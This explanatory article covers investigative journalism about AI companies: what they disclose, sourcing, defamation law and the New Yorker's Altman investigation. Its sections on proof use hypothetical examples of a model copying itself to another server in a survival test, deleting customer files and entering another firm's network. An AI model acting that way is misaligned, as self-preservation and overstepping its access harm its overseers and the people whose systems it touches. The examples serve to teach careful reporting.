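# Investigative journalism about AI companies: evidence, sources and public attention

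## Who investigates AI companies, and why is it hard?

Investigative journalism about AI companies establishes facts about the makers of advanced artificial intelligence that someone in a position of power has not disclosed. This is usually the company itself, but it can also be a supplier or a town council that has signed a confidentiality agreement. Reporters look into how companies train their systems, what goes wrong with those systems, where the money comes from, and how much electricity and water the computers use.

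The usual definition of investigative journalism comes from Hunter's *Story-Based Inquiry*, a UNESCO handbook (second edition, 2026). Under this definition, the reporter exposes matters that a powerful person hides on purpose, or that are hidden by accident behind "a chaotic mass of facts and circumstances". The definition is repeated in *What Is Investigative Journalism?* by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN), an international association of non-profit journalism groups.

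Most writing about AI companies is not investigative. A product story passes on what a company has chosen to announce, and a commentary argues from facts that are already public. GIJN also excludes "leak journalism", or quick scoops from documents or tips handed over by someone, typically a politician. Researchers at the Center for News, Technology & Innovation (CNTI) describe investigative work as starting from a hypothesis or an accusation, which the evidence then confirms or weakens. In practice, these categories overlap. A leaked document often starts an investigation, and a company can decide to announce something because it expects a leak. In June 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent regulators its first paperwork for a stock-market listing and told the public at once. *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes the company's reason: "We expect it to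 leak so we're just announcing it".

### What an AI developer makes, and what it keeps secret

An AI developer is a company that trains its own large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. A guide for reporters by GIJN and the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, divides the business into data, computing power, models and applications. The developer first gathers text, images and video, much of it from the internet, and large numbers of low-paid workers label and clean this training data. In the training run, many specialised chips work through the data for a long time and adjust the huge set of numbers at the core of the model until it gets good at predicting or producing text. The chips are housed in data centres, large buildings full of computers that need a great deal of power and, often, water for cooling. Developers own some of these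 buildings and rent space in others. After training, staff test the model, and the developer may then offer it to customers, keep it for internal use, or take it no further.

At each of these steps the company knows things that outsiders don't: whose data it used, how many chips ran and for how long, what the tests found, which accidents happened, and which models it has never announced. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the most systematic count of what companies disclose, scored 13 companies on 100 items of information about each company's flagship model. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Companies disclosed on average 15% of the items on basic properties of the training data, such as its size and the languages in it, and 26% of the items on computing power, or "compute". Nine named the company that supplied their compute,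 but only IBM and Writer (a firm that sells to businesses) revealed how much compute the final training run took. OpenAI and Anthropic scored zero on compute.

Companies did better on monitoring after release, which includes whether they report security incidents and misuse. The average score was 43%, with OpenAI at 71% and xAI at 0%.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates the change, since Wan and colleagues rewrote many of the questions and added new companies in 2025. But some of the fall reflects companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gave figures for training compute and energy in 2024 but withheld them in 2025. The index also covers only one released model per company, so unreleased models don't affect the score, which is an important gap for reporters.

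Companies can have reasons for this secrecy other than hiding wrongdoing. Publishers and authors are suing several developers over copyright, and a list of training data would help the plaintiffs; Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Competitors could also use chip counts to estimate how large the next model might be. Wan and colleagues accept both explanations but take IBM's score of 95 under the same conditions as a sign that disclosure is largely a choice. The comparison is a little unfair to the largest developers, because IBM put the total cost of the model in question at $10 million, and a company with that budget gives away far less by publishing it than one that spends billions.

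### Why ordinary reporting methods yield less

Reporters who cover a bank or an airline start from public documents. A company listed on an American exchange has to publish audited accounts and describe its main risks in filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Private companies have to publish almost none of this, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all grew very large while private. Google's parent company and Meta have filed for many years, but their accounts cover the whole corporation, including advertising, and contain little about any one model.

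This changed somewhat in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), sold shares to the public in June. Anthropic followed in November and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But companies can start the listing process by giving the SEC a confidential draft. Anthropic announced its draft at the start of June, and the public couldn't read the full text, known as an S-1, until late October.

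Anthropic's S-1 filing disclosed a lot about money and control. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute and a special class of share that lets the founders largely run the company. The filing contained less about danger, despite its length. Anthropic did warn investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing's discussion of risk concerns losses to shareholders and hardly covers the risks to everyone else. This focus broadly follows securities law, which requires a company to tell investors what could hurt their investment. A company can usually do that without describing what a particular model did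 in a particular test.

Newer laws deal with safety more directly. The European Union's AI Act and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act both require disclosures from large developers. California's law requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) in The Paypers, a trade publication. But incident reports go to the state, and journalists may never see them.

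Facts about an AI company sometimes appear first in another company's filings. Months before Anthropic's S-1 was public, a SpaceX filing disclosed that Anthropic was renting SpaceX's data centres. InterCapital's investor note *Meet the Father of Claude* gives the terms as $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with either side able to leave at 90 days' notice.

Another standard tool is the public-records request, a legal demand for documents under a freedom of information law. It applies to government bodies but not private developers, so reporters have to request documents from the councils, utilities and agencies that deal with the company. At a November 2025 meeting of about 100 journalists and researchers, which GIJN describes in *Holding the Power of Big Tech Accountable*, participants recommended asking for simple papers, such as purchasing contracts and user manuals, before technical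 material.

Reporters can also test a system from the outside. The news site Rest of World analysed 3,000 pictures from the image generator Midjourney and found crude national stereotypes. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism collected thousands of fare quotes to work out how the ride-hailing app Grab set its prices. This is strong evidence because anyone with access can repeat the test. But the method only works on products the public can use, so reporters can't use it to investigate an unreleased model, a training run or an accident inside a laboratory.

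Reporters mostly depend on insiders for such evidence: present or former employees, contractors or outside testers with first-hand knowledge. Often only a small team has seen the evidence, and many of its members are bound by secrecy agreements that bar them from disclosing company information or criticising the company. The law gives limited protection to some who speak anyway. The journalists at the GIJN meeting named such agreements as a common obstacle, along with threats of lawsuits and pressure on sources. A reporter who obtains a document may still struggle to understand it. A table of test scores means little to someone who does not know which version of the model was tested or how many attempts it had.

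### Who does the work

Newspapers and wire services have the lawyers and the reach to investigate AI companies. Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter, made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the *Financial Times* verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives OpenAI's revenue for the year as $13.07 billion and its operating loss as $20.92 billion. The Associated Press, a US wire service, has run a project on AI's effects around the world and published an account of its methods, which appears in the Pulitzer Center's *Additional Resources*.

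The specialist press has fewer readers but often has sources closer to the companies. The Information, a subscription site for the technology industry, reported in November 2024 that OpenAI staff saw less improvement than they had hoped for in an unreleased model code-named Orion. In 2024, 404 Media, owned and run by four former Vice journalists, used internal Nvidia messages and emails to show that the chip maker was downloading enormous amounts of online video to train AI. Nvidia said it was complying with copyright law.

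Local newsrooms tend to find stories about the physical side of the business first, since data centres affect the people who live nearby. *The Oregonian* asked the city of The Dalles how much water Google's data centres there used. The city went to court to keep the number secret, gave up after about a year, and released records showing that Google used more than a quarter of the city's supply.

Non-profit programmes pay for work that a single newsroom might not attempt. The Pulitzer Center runs the AI Accountability Network, a group of reporting fellows. One of them, Laís Martins, found that a planned TikTok data centre in Brazil would use as much electricity as 2.2 million people. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) mainly trains reporters and publishes methods. How newsrooms earn money also affects which of these stories appear.

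Reporters also use figures from research bodies. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the compute used for individual models from public information. Wan and colleagues used these estimates to point out that the models that probably took the most compute come from the developers that disclose the least about it. No company's disclosures could have supported this point.

Books let reporters take the longest view. Karen Hao, who has covered the industry since 2018, wrote *Empire of AI*, which compares the leading developers to historical empires that took data, labour and land from others. She has since urged reporters, at the GIJN meeting and in *Karen Hao on AI Narratives Reporters Should Deconstruct*, to put power at the centre of their work and to doubt the industry's claims that AI is inevitable, neutral or immaterial. Her advice addresses a real weakness, since much AI coverage follows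 company announcements. But a reporter who starts out sure that a company is an empire may stop looking for evidence against the idea. Treating it as a hypothesis that research can weaken as well as confirm, as CNTI describes, helps guard against this.

### Agreements with sources

An insider who might lose a job will seldom talk without an agreement about what the reporter may print. AP (2024) tells its journalists to settle the terms before the interview starts, and the News Literacy Project's *Evaluating unnamed sources in news reports* sets out the agency's definitions:

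- On the record: the reporter may use the information and quote the source by name.
- On background: the reporter may publish the information on conditions that the two negotiate, usually with a description of the source's position in place of the name.
- On deep background: the reporter may publish the information but may not attribute it to anyone, even an unnamed person.
- Off the record: the reporter may not publish the information, though it can guide a search for confirmation elsewhere.

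Experienced journalists disagree about what these phrases mean, so the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices*, guidance from New York University, advises reporters to avoid the jargon and state the terms in plain words, including the exact description of the source that will appear in print. The agreement can be a binding contract. It should also let the reporter tell an editor the source's name, as most newsrooms require.

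The description of an anonymous source matters because readers have no other way to judge the source. They have much more reason to trust "a person who read the board minutes" than "a person familiar with the company". But a precise description can help the company identify the source. If eight people at an AI developer saw a test result, citing "a person who saw the test result" gives the company a short list of suspects.

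Sources also have motives. A former employee of a developer may own its shares, resent a dismissal, or work for a competitor. Such motives do not make the information false, but they are why reporters look for corroboration from a second source whose knowledge does not come from the first.

### The right of reply

Before publication, the reporter puts the specific allegations to the company and gives it time to answer. Journalists call the final request a "no surprises" letter. According to GIJN's *Seeking Comment for Your Investigation*, the letter lists the main assertions point by point, asks for an interview and sets a clear deadline, without revealing where the information came from. The time allowed can range from a day to a month. The team behind the Panama Papers, a 2016 investigation of offshore companies, gave its subjects four weeks. Will Fitzgibbon of the International Consortium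 of Investigative Journalists, which led that project, suggests that reporters be able to show they made five earnest attempts to reach a subject who will not cooperate. Reporters should save copies of any web pages they rely on before sending the letter, since the subject may change or delete them.

In the United States, telling people about accusations against them before publication is a professional norm, and reporters make exceptions mainly where a warning would put people in danger. British broadcasters have a firmer duty, because the code of their regulator, Ofcom, requires them to notify anyone a programme accuses of wrongdoing, according to the London law firm Keystone Law.

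Companies often do not answer reporters' questions. Among the investigations in the GIJN and Pulitzer Center guide, Midjourney and TikTok did not respond, and Meta, citing continuing litigation, declined to discuss a report in *The Atlantic* that it had trained a model on pirated books. A denial is harder to handle. Alix Freedman, head of ethics at Thomson Reuters, warned in the GIJN article that treating company denials as lies had caused trouble at every news organisation she had worked for, because the people who issued them sometimes did not know the facts. This is especially important to consider with AI developers, because a spokesperson can honestly deny an incident that the engineers have not yet noticed.

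## Which claims can a reporter establish, and how much proof does each need?

Whether a company's denial contradicts a story depends on what the story claims. If an employee of an AI developer leaks an internal report about an accident, the leak may show only that someone at the company described an accident. The reporter needs more evidence to show that the accident happened as described, and still more to show that the chief executive knew about it.

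Claims about AI companies fall roughly into five kinds, from easiest to hardest to prove: that a document exists or an event happened, that a company did something, that a quantity is a certain size, that executives knew or intended something, and that a technology is dangerous. This order is a rule of thumb, since it may well be harder to prove that a secret meeting happened than to prove the size of a water bill.

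### A document or event exists

A reporter establishes that a document exists by obtaining it and showing that it is genuine. The reporter can ask the named recipients whether they remember it, check its dates and project names against other records, and see whether the company disputes it. A genuine document may still be wrong, an early draft, or one page of a longer paper that reaches a different conclusion. The best evidence for an event is a record made at the time, such as a server log, together with an account from someone who was there. A person who sounds like a witness may only be repeating what a colleague said.

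Occasionally the document is itself what the reporter is investigating. The Spanish news site El Confidencial obtained the formula of an AI system that Catalan prisons use to predict who will commit a future crime, according to GIJN. The reporters used it to work out which factors raised a prisoner's score, and concluded that some were discriminatory or irrelevant. A leak from a large AI developer would rarely establish as much, because even someone who had all the numbers inside a language model could not tell how it will behave just by reading them.

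### A company did something

A reporter who claims that a company did something has to establish both the act and the company's responsibility for it. Evidence can come from contracts, payments, internal messages, people who took part and the behaviour of a product. The Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism collected fare quotes from Grab and found that the app always added a surge fee meant only for heavy traffic. One odd fare could be a glitch, but thousands with the same fee are hard to explain that way. Grab replied that it had cooperated with the regulator's inquiry, but did not address whether the finding was right.

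Other explanations often concern who acted. A contractor may have done the work, or an employee may have acted without permission. At an AI company, an AI system may also have taken an action that nobody at the company ordered. "The company's model entered another firm's network" and "the company entered another firm's network" are therefore different allegations, and evidence for the first may not support the second.

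### A quantity has a given size

A meter reading or an audited account is usually enough to establish a figure, provided the reporter knows what it measures. Most errors come from confusion over definitions. For example, a hypothetical data centre might have a grid connection of 150 megawatts (MW) and computing equipment that can draw 100 MW. If the equipment runs at 60% of its maximum on average, and cooling and other overheads add a fifth, the site uses an average of 72 MW. An article could give any of these three figures as the centre's "power", and the largest is about twice the smallest.

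Plans pose a similar problem, since a company may never build what it has applied to build. If there is no direct measurement, a reporter can publish an estimate as a range, along with the method and the name of whoever made it. Agreement among several published estimates means little if they all come from one press release.

### Executives knew or intended something

Useful evidence of what an executive knew includes a message to the executive and the reply, minutes of a meeting, sworn testimony, and accounts from several people who were in the room. A message without a reply is much weaker, since the executive may not have read it. Even an executive who read a warning may have believed that the engineers had fixed the problem. Intent is harder to prove than knowledge, because carelessness and haste can produce the same conduct as a plan. An allegation that a company is hiding a model or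 an accident is partly a claim about knowledge, because people can't hide something they don't know about.

An internal message can leave open what people in an organization knew. In March 2023 the *New York Times* wrongly reported that Kai Spears, a University of Alabama basketball player, had been in a car at the scene of a fatal shooting. Soon after publication the paper's standards editor, Phil Corbett, emailed the sports editors, "I hope we're right on this". Columbia Journalism Review's *How the New York Times lost a defamation trial* (2026) explains that the email reached the court record only because Corbett had taken the paper's lawyers off the chain, which removed its legal privilege. The email proves that a senior editor was worried, but not that anyone at the paper knew the story was false.

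### A technology is dangerous

A reporter can establish that a model did something in a test. This requires the transcript, the test conditions, including what the testers told the model to do, and a count of how often the behaviour appeared. Suppose a model copied itself to another server in 3 of 1,000 attempts, after testers had told it to survive at any cost. "The model copied itself in a test" would be true but would leave out the instruction and how rare the behaviour was. The instruction may have prompted the behaviour, or the test software may have had a fault. Finding out whether the model would do the same in ordinary use takes more experiments.

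A reporter can also use an internal survey or enough interviews to establish that staff privately put the risk of a catastrophe at, for example, 10%. But reporting alone cannot establish that 10% is right, because the catastrophe has not happened and there are not enough similar cases to calculate a frequency. Interviewing more employees shows how many hold the view but adds little evidence that it is correct, since colleagues have mostly seen the same test results and heard the same arguments. Their estimates could be too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to take safety jobs, or too low, because the most worried have left and the rest own shares. To judge the number, a reporter would have to judge the research and arguments behind it, on which experts disagree. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction,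 reporters could confirm his resignation and his words but not his forecast.

Such estimates can still be news. If a developer's staff put the risk at 10% while its executives tell legislators that it is negligible, a reporter can establish that discrepancy without settling who is right. Critics can fairly object when a headline presents the estimate as a finding, without attribution.

Harm that has already happened is easier to report because reporters can document each failure as a separate event. Hera Rizwan found that a facial recognition app used to distribute food rations in India failed to recognise some pregnant and nursing women, whose faces no longer matched old photographs in government databases.

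### Wording that fits the evidence

Reuters' handbook, *Standards & Values*, tells journalists to state clearly what they don't know and to try to disprove a story as well as prove it. It also warns against using words such as "surge" for a modest rise. The table uses invented examples to show how the same caution applies to the five kinds of claim.

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
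|---|---|---|
| An internal report, which two recipients confirm is genuine | "An internal report describes the model deleting customer files" | "The model deleted customer files" |
| Server logs, and an engineer who restored the files | "The company's model deleted customer files in March" | "The company destroyed customer files" |
| A permit for a 150 MW grid connection | "The site has permission to draw up to 150 MW" | "The site uses 150 MW" |
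| An emailed warning and the chief executive's reply | "An engineer warned the chief executive on 4 May, and she replied that day" | "The chief executive knew the model was unsafe" |
| A survey of the safety team | "Half the safety team put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more" | "The model has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe" |

### How much a second source adds

The value of corroboration depends on how each source learned the information. The following calculation uses illustrative numbers because reporters rarely have real ones.

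Suppose that 5% of rumours about concealed accidents are true, so that 2,000 rumours include 100 true ones and 1,900 false ones. Suppose also that a well-placed source confirms half of the true rumours and 5% of the false ones, which makes her ten times more likely to confirm a rumour if it is true. She confirms 50 true rumours and 95 false ones, so a rumour she confirms has a 34% chance of being true (50 out of 145). Even with a good source, the story is more likely to be wrong than right, because false rumours are so much more common than true ones.

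A second, independent source who is equally reliable would confirm 25 of the 50 remaining true rumours and about 5 of the 95 false ones, so a rumour that both sources confirm has an 84% probability of being true. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result. The odds start at 1 to 19, and each independent confirmation multiplies them by ten, to 10 to 19 and then 100 to 19.

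If both sources only read the same memo, the second will confirm whatever the first confirmed, whether or not the memo was right. The second source therefore confirms all 50 true rumours and all 95 false ones, and the probability that a confirmed rumour is true stays near 34%. It may rise a little, because a second reader makes it less likely that the first misread the memo or made it up. Their agreement is strong evidence for the more modest claim that the memo exists and contains the allegation. The reporter can write "an internal memo states that" with some confidence, while still not knowing whether the memo is correct.

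When several employees know of an incident only from the same internal message, their accounts don't independently confirm it. This is probably common at AI developers. An engineer who saw the logs or a customer who lost files would be better corroboration, so reporters need to ask each source how they know.

How much proof a claim needs also depends on how probable it was to begin with. If a claim starts at 50% because companies often do what it describes, one source of this quality raises it to 91%. Two such sources raise a claim that starts at 1 in 1,000 to only 9%.

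A company's denial can be included in the same calculation. If the company would deny a true story nine times out of ten and a false one every time, its denial lowers the probability that the story is true only from 84% to 83%. A denial with checkable details, such as a record showing that the server was switched off, deserves far more weight, because a company could seldom provide such details if the story were true.

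### Defamation in the United States

A newsroom that publishes a false and damaging claim about someone may face a defamation suit. American law treats public and private claimants differently. In *New York Times Co. v. Sullivan* (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a public official must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. The court later extended this rule to public figures. These claimants therefore have to prove what was in the journalists' minds, which is one of the harder kinds of claim to establish, as described above.

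The U.S. Supreme Court lets each state decide what degree of fault a private individual must prove in a defamation suit, as long as the state requires some fault. Alabama requires negligence, roughly a failure to take reasonable care.

Two suits against the *New York Times* show how the standard of proof differs for public and private figures. In 2017 the paper published an editorial that falsely linked Sarah Palin, a former governor of Alaska, to a mass shooting. She lost in 2022, and a second jury rejected her claim after about two hours of deliberation, according to Axios' *Sarah Palin loses defamation retrial against NYT* (2025). In August 2026 a jury awarded the basketball player Spears $9.25 million, which the judge later cut to $4.75 million. Both sides had agreed that Spears was a private figure, as the media critic Kennedy (2026) notes in *Public figures, private figures and why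 the difference matters*. The paper said it had made an honest mistake, a defence that Kennedy thinks works against a claim of actual malice but not necessarily against one of negligence.

The Spears story claimed that a particular person was present at an event, which is the easiest kind of claim to establish. Mark Mayfield, a retired journalism professor, testified that The New York Times had relied on a single source with second-hand knowledge. The reporter did speak to Spears, but his question assumed that Spears had been in the car. The paper also sent the university a list of questions without a deadline and published less than three hours later. This account comes from BirminghamWatch's *The UA journalism professor vs. The New York Times* (2026), a commentary by a friend of Mayfield's, and Spears's side paid Mayfield $300 an hour. But the outline of the case doesn't depend on him,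 because the paper's own correction, quoted in Front Office Sports' *New York Times Loses $9.25M Defamation Verdict to Ex-Alabama Player* (2026), attributes the error to "a person familiar with the case". The paper published that correction after 79 days, and only after Spears had sued. Under Alabama law, a retraction within 10 days could have spared it punitive damages, which made up $7.5 million of the original award.

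Accounts differ on the number of sources. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *The New York Times Company v. Spears* (2025) refers to two confidential sources, while Kennedy quotes the *Times*' own report of the verdict, which mentions one. A second source would have added little if both had relied on the same mistaken account. The *Times* maintains that the verdict is "contrary to law and not supported by the evidence", according to Associated Press' *Jury says New York Times defamed Ala. basketball player* (2026).

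Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974), whether someone is a public figure depends on their role in the particular controversy. The chief executive of a large AI developer would very probably qualify in a dispute over the company's safety record, but a junior engineer blamed in a story for an accident probably would not. A reporter may therefore face the most legal risk when writing about the least powerful person in a story, which is another reason to leave out names that readers don't need.

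These rules look fairly secure for now. In June 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a case that would have let it reconsider *Sullivan*. Quinn reports in *Supreme Court turns away Alan Dershowitz's defamation case against CNN* that only Justices Thomas and Gorsuch have criticised *Sullivan*, and that both dissented from the refusal to hear the case.

### Defamation in England

English law puts more of the burden on the publisher. A claimant must first show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. For a company that trades for profit, this means serious financial loss, according to the *Defamation Act 2013 Explanatory Notes* (2013). An AI developer might struggle to sue over a story that embarrassed it but didn't drive away customers or investors. An executive named in the same story would not need to show financial loss.

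A publisher who relies on the defence of truth has to prove that the statement was substantially true, so small errors do not defeat the defence. In *Chase v News Group Newspapers*, the Court of Appeal asked whether the "sting" of the libel was true, not whether every word was.

Attributing an allegation to a source protects reporters less than they might expect. Under the repetition rule, a publisher cannot defend a false allegation by proving that someone else made it. A publisher that prints "A former employee says the company faked its safety tests" and defends it as true has to prove that the company faked the tests, even if the employee did say so.

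Two other defences help investigative reporters more. The first, honest opinion, covers a statement that readers would recognise as opinion, if it indicates its basis and an honest person could have held that view on the facts. An inference from facts can count as opinion, so reporters have a legal as well as an editorial reason to set out the documents and then label the conclusion they draw from them as opinion.

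The public interest defence, in section 4 of the *Defamation Act 2013*, applies if the statement concerned a matter of public interest and the publisher reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest. A merely interesting subject is not enough. Oxford University Press's *McNae's*, a law textbook for journalists, points out that the defence can protect a story the publisher cannot prove true. It grew out of the defence for responsible journalism that the courts developed in *Reynolds v Times Newspapers*. The law firm Farrer & Co, in *Is it interesting?*, reads *Economou v de Freitas*, an early case under the Act, as putting great weight on whether the publisher's belief was reasonable. Notes of calls, attempts at corroboration and a genuine request for comment help to show that it was.

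The Act relaxes the need to verify allegations when a publisher reports a dispute accurately and impartially, such as one in which a developer and a dismissed researcher accuse each other in public. A newspaper loses this exception if it adopts one side's allegations as its own.

### Anonymous sources

Sources often won't reveal corruption or high-level disagreements in their organisations under their own names, according to the *Washington Post*'s policy on anonymous sources, reproduced by Accountable Journalism. The Associated Press's *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* cites Watergate and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as stories that anonymous sources helped break.

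One objection to anonymous sources is that readers cannot check them, even when the article describes the person's position. In a reader survey published by Poynter (2005), a journalism training institute, one respondent called anonymous sources "the journalistic equivalent of the 'nuclear option'" and argued that newspapers should not use what they cannot independently verify. That standard is reasonable, but applied strictly, it would rule out some true and important stories that only one or two people can tell.

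The Associated Press allows anonymous material only if it is information, not opinion or speculation, is vital to the story and is available only on condition of anonymity. The source must be reliable and in a position to know. A manager has to approve the material, and the agency routinely requires more than one independent source. Its reporters should describe the source as specifically as possible, mention the source's motive where relevant and explain how they obtained any leaked documents.

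Reuters will publish a story from a single anonymous source only in exceptional cases, with special authorisation, and only if the source has direct knowledge. Its journalists may not write "sources" when they have only one. They also may not quote the same person by name saying one thing and anonymously saying the opposite. This would stop a company spokesperson from denying a problem by name and confirming it anonymously in the same article.

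These rules let an editor check what readers can't. Readers still have to trust the newsroom to follow the rules, and the Spears case gives some reason for doubt. The reporter testified that he had followed the paper's standards on anonymous sources, and Kennedy argues that if he did, the paper should re-examine those standards. It is better to publish the underlying documents when this won't expose the source, because readers can then judge part of the evidence themselves.

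The Associated Press ban on anonymous opinion matters particularly for stories about AI risk. An unnamed engineer's statement that a model failed a safety test is information, and a reporter can look for the test record. The same engineer's belief that AI has a one in five chance of killing everyone is an opinion, and its weight depends largely on who holds it and why, so the engineer would need to give that estimate on the record. An internal survey of the whole team would count as information, because it can establish how opinion is distributed among the staff.

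## How do reporters get and test evidence from inside an AI company?

In April 2026 the *New Yorker* published an investigation of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. It is useful for studying how such reporting works because readers can compare parts of it with sworn testimony, which they can seldom do with a story built on anonymous sources. At the time, Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs its competitor xAI, was suing the company over some of the same events, and lawyers questioned two of the central people in the story under oath.

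In posts on X quoted in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, Farrow said that over a year and a half, he and Marantz interviewed more than 100 people, reviewed internal memos and obtained over 200 pages of documents related to a close colleague of Altman's. The colleague was Dario Amodei, who led research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. The memos came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who collected evidence against Altman for board members in autumn 2023. The board fired Altman that November and took him back within days.

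### Finding people who were there

Farrow and Marantz began with the week of the firing, according to WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a radio interview with the magazine's editor. Starting from a single event makes the search easier because only a limited number of directors, executives, lawyers and investors took part in that week's decisions. A reporter can list them and ask each one who else was involved. For a technical story, the author lists on research papers and the credits in a developer's reports show who built or tested a model, and career sites show who has left recently. Former employees often talk more freely than current ones, but they may know nothing about what happened after they left.

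Reporters can also use a leaked document to find people to interview, including people its author had not spoken to. In his memo, Sutskever suggested colleagues the directors might want to question and named others who had been at particular meetings. OpenAI's lawyer asked him about them in October 2025 at his deposition, where lawyers question a witness under oath before trial. He had not spoken to the people she named. "It didn't occur to me", he said, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, and he did not recall discussing it with the directors either.

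Published stories also bring in new sources. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, a 404 Media article about the contractors who read ChatGPT conversations, Cox (2026) asked other reviewers at OpenAI and Anthropic to get in touch, using a device their employer did not own.

Reporters need evidence for a claim even when many sources repeat it. Farrow told WNYC Studios that he received close to a dozen calls from government officials, investment firms and competitors about damaging rumours about Altman's private life, and that people across the industry repeated the rumours as common knowledge. He and Marantz investigated the most serious claim for months and found no evidence for it. They found that Altman's opponents were spreading the rumours, in some cases through dossiers from intermediaries. Farrow said Musk was paying those intermediaries. Musk declined an interview, but people acting for him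 answered some of the magazine's questions.

### Obtaining the documents

A source may hand over a file, send photographs of a screen, or let the reporter read a document without keeping it. A reporter who has kept a copy can check it again when a new witness disputes a date, or show it to a specialist, while one who has only read the document must rely on notes and memory. Reporters often signal the difference with words such as "obtained" and "seen by". Farrow's post uses "reviewed" for the internal memos and "obtained" for the 200 pages, though he may not have meant the distinction strictly.

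Sutskever sent the memo to the directors through a form of disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. But he testified that his lawyers had a copy of a second memo, about OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Sensitive papers tend to survive this way because people who expect a dispute keep records and give them to their lawyers.

### Is the document genuine?

Reporters start by establishing who wrote a document, who has held it since, and how it reached them. The origins of Sutskever's memo are unusually well documented because he testified about it in the deposition. He confirmed that he wrote the 52-page memo and sent it only to the independent directors. He thought one of them, Adam D'Angelo, had most likely asked for it. Most or all of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. An author's sworn confirmation is about the strongest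 authentication available, but few reporters have it when they publish.

Metadata is information stored with a file, such as when someone created it, on which account and with what software. It can expose a careless forgery, such as a memo dated 2023 in a file whose first version dates from 2025. However, copying or exporting a file can change these details, many messaging apps remove them, and a forger can edit them. A screenshot's metadata shows at best when someone took the screenshot, not when the conversation in it happened. For a document made up largely of screenshots, like Sutskever's, a reporter can learn more by finding another participant who still has the messages.

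A document is internally consistent if its names, job titles, project names and dates fit together and match what the reporter knows from elsewhere. OpenAI's lawyer tried this check when she asked Sutskever whether Jason Kwon, an executive who appears in the memo, had been general counsel at the time. Sutskever could not remember. A wrong title is a reason to check when the page was written, but it doesn't prove forgery, because genuine documents contain mistakes too. Consistency is weaker evidence now that a forger can ask a language model for a convincing corporate memo.

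The *New Yorker* relied on about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever compiled, according to Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire*, but the memo in the court case had 52 pages. The memo about Brockman or a later version with added pages may explain the difference, and a reporter would want to know which before describing what the directors had read.

A reporter can compare a document line by line with a copy that someone else received separately. This can reveal missing pages and altered sentences.

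The last check is to ask the company about the document. Companies often confirm that a document is real but dispute what it means, because a false denial could embarrass them later. If the company declines to comment, that doesn't show whether the document is genuine. Reporters usually quote or describe the passages they plan to use instead of sending the file, because some organisations give each recipient a slightly different version and an exact copy could identify the person who leaked it.

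### Where the allegations came from

Sutskever opened the memo by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Some of his evidence was second-hand. He wrote that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Under questioning, he said he heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive. He never checked it with Lightcap. He also relied on Murati alone for the claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman.

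Sutskever was asked whether it had been a mistake to rely on second-hand knowledge. He said that such knowledge can be useful but is "an invitation for further investigation", and he did not withdraw his view of Altman. Where Murati was his only informant, a reporter who had both his memo and an interview with her would still have only one source.

Murati later said, in video testimony played at the trial in May 2026, that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Under Threat of Perjury*. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. This appears to be an episode from Sutskever's memo, which accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion on the safety board. Her testimony is better evidence than the memo because she heard Altman's words herself and risked a perjury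 charge if she lied. But it does not add a second source, since she was Sutskever's source. Testimony from Kwon, or a legal opinion written at the time, would be independent corroboration.

Other complaints were more independent of Murati. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, another OpenAI executive, left in 2020 and described Altman's tactics to people around them as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse", according to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, as cited by Fortune (2025). Those complaints concern an earlier period than the 2023 crisis, and they are open to question because the Amodeis went on to found a competitor. The documents the *New Yorker* used reportedly date from when Dario Amodei still worked at OpenAI, but he had interests inside the company too. Sutskever wrote that Amodei had wanted to run all of its research and have Brockman fired.

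Farrow and Marantz said they found no single piece of decisive evidence, only an accumulation of smaller incidents. The strength of such a case depends on how many of the incidents hold up on their own. Ten stories from one person who had fallen out with Altman are much weaker evidence than five from people who worked with him in different years. Altman's record seems to me to fall between these cases, but closer to the second. It is well established that several senior colleagues came to distrust him at different times, but usually much less certain whether he lied in a given conversation.

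### Putting events in order

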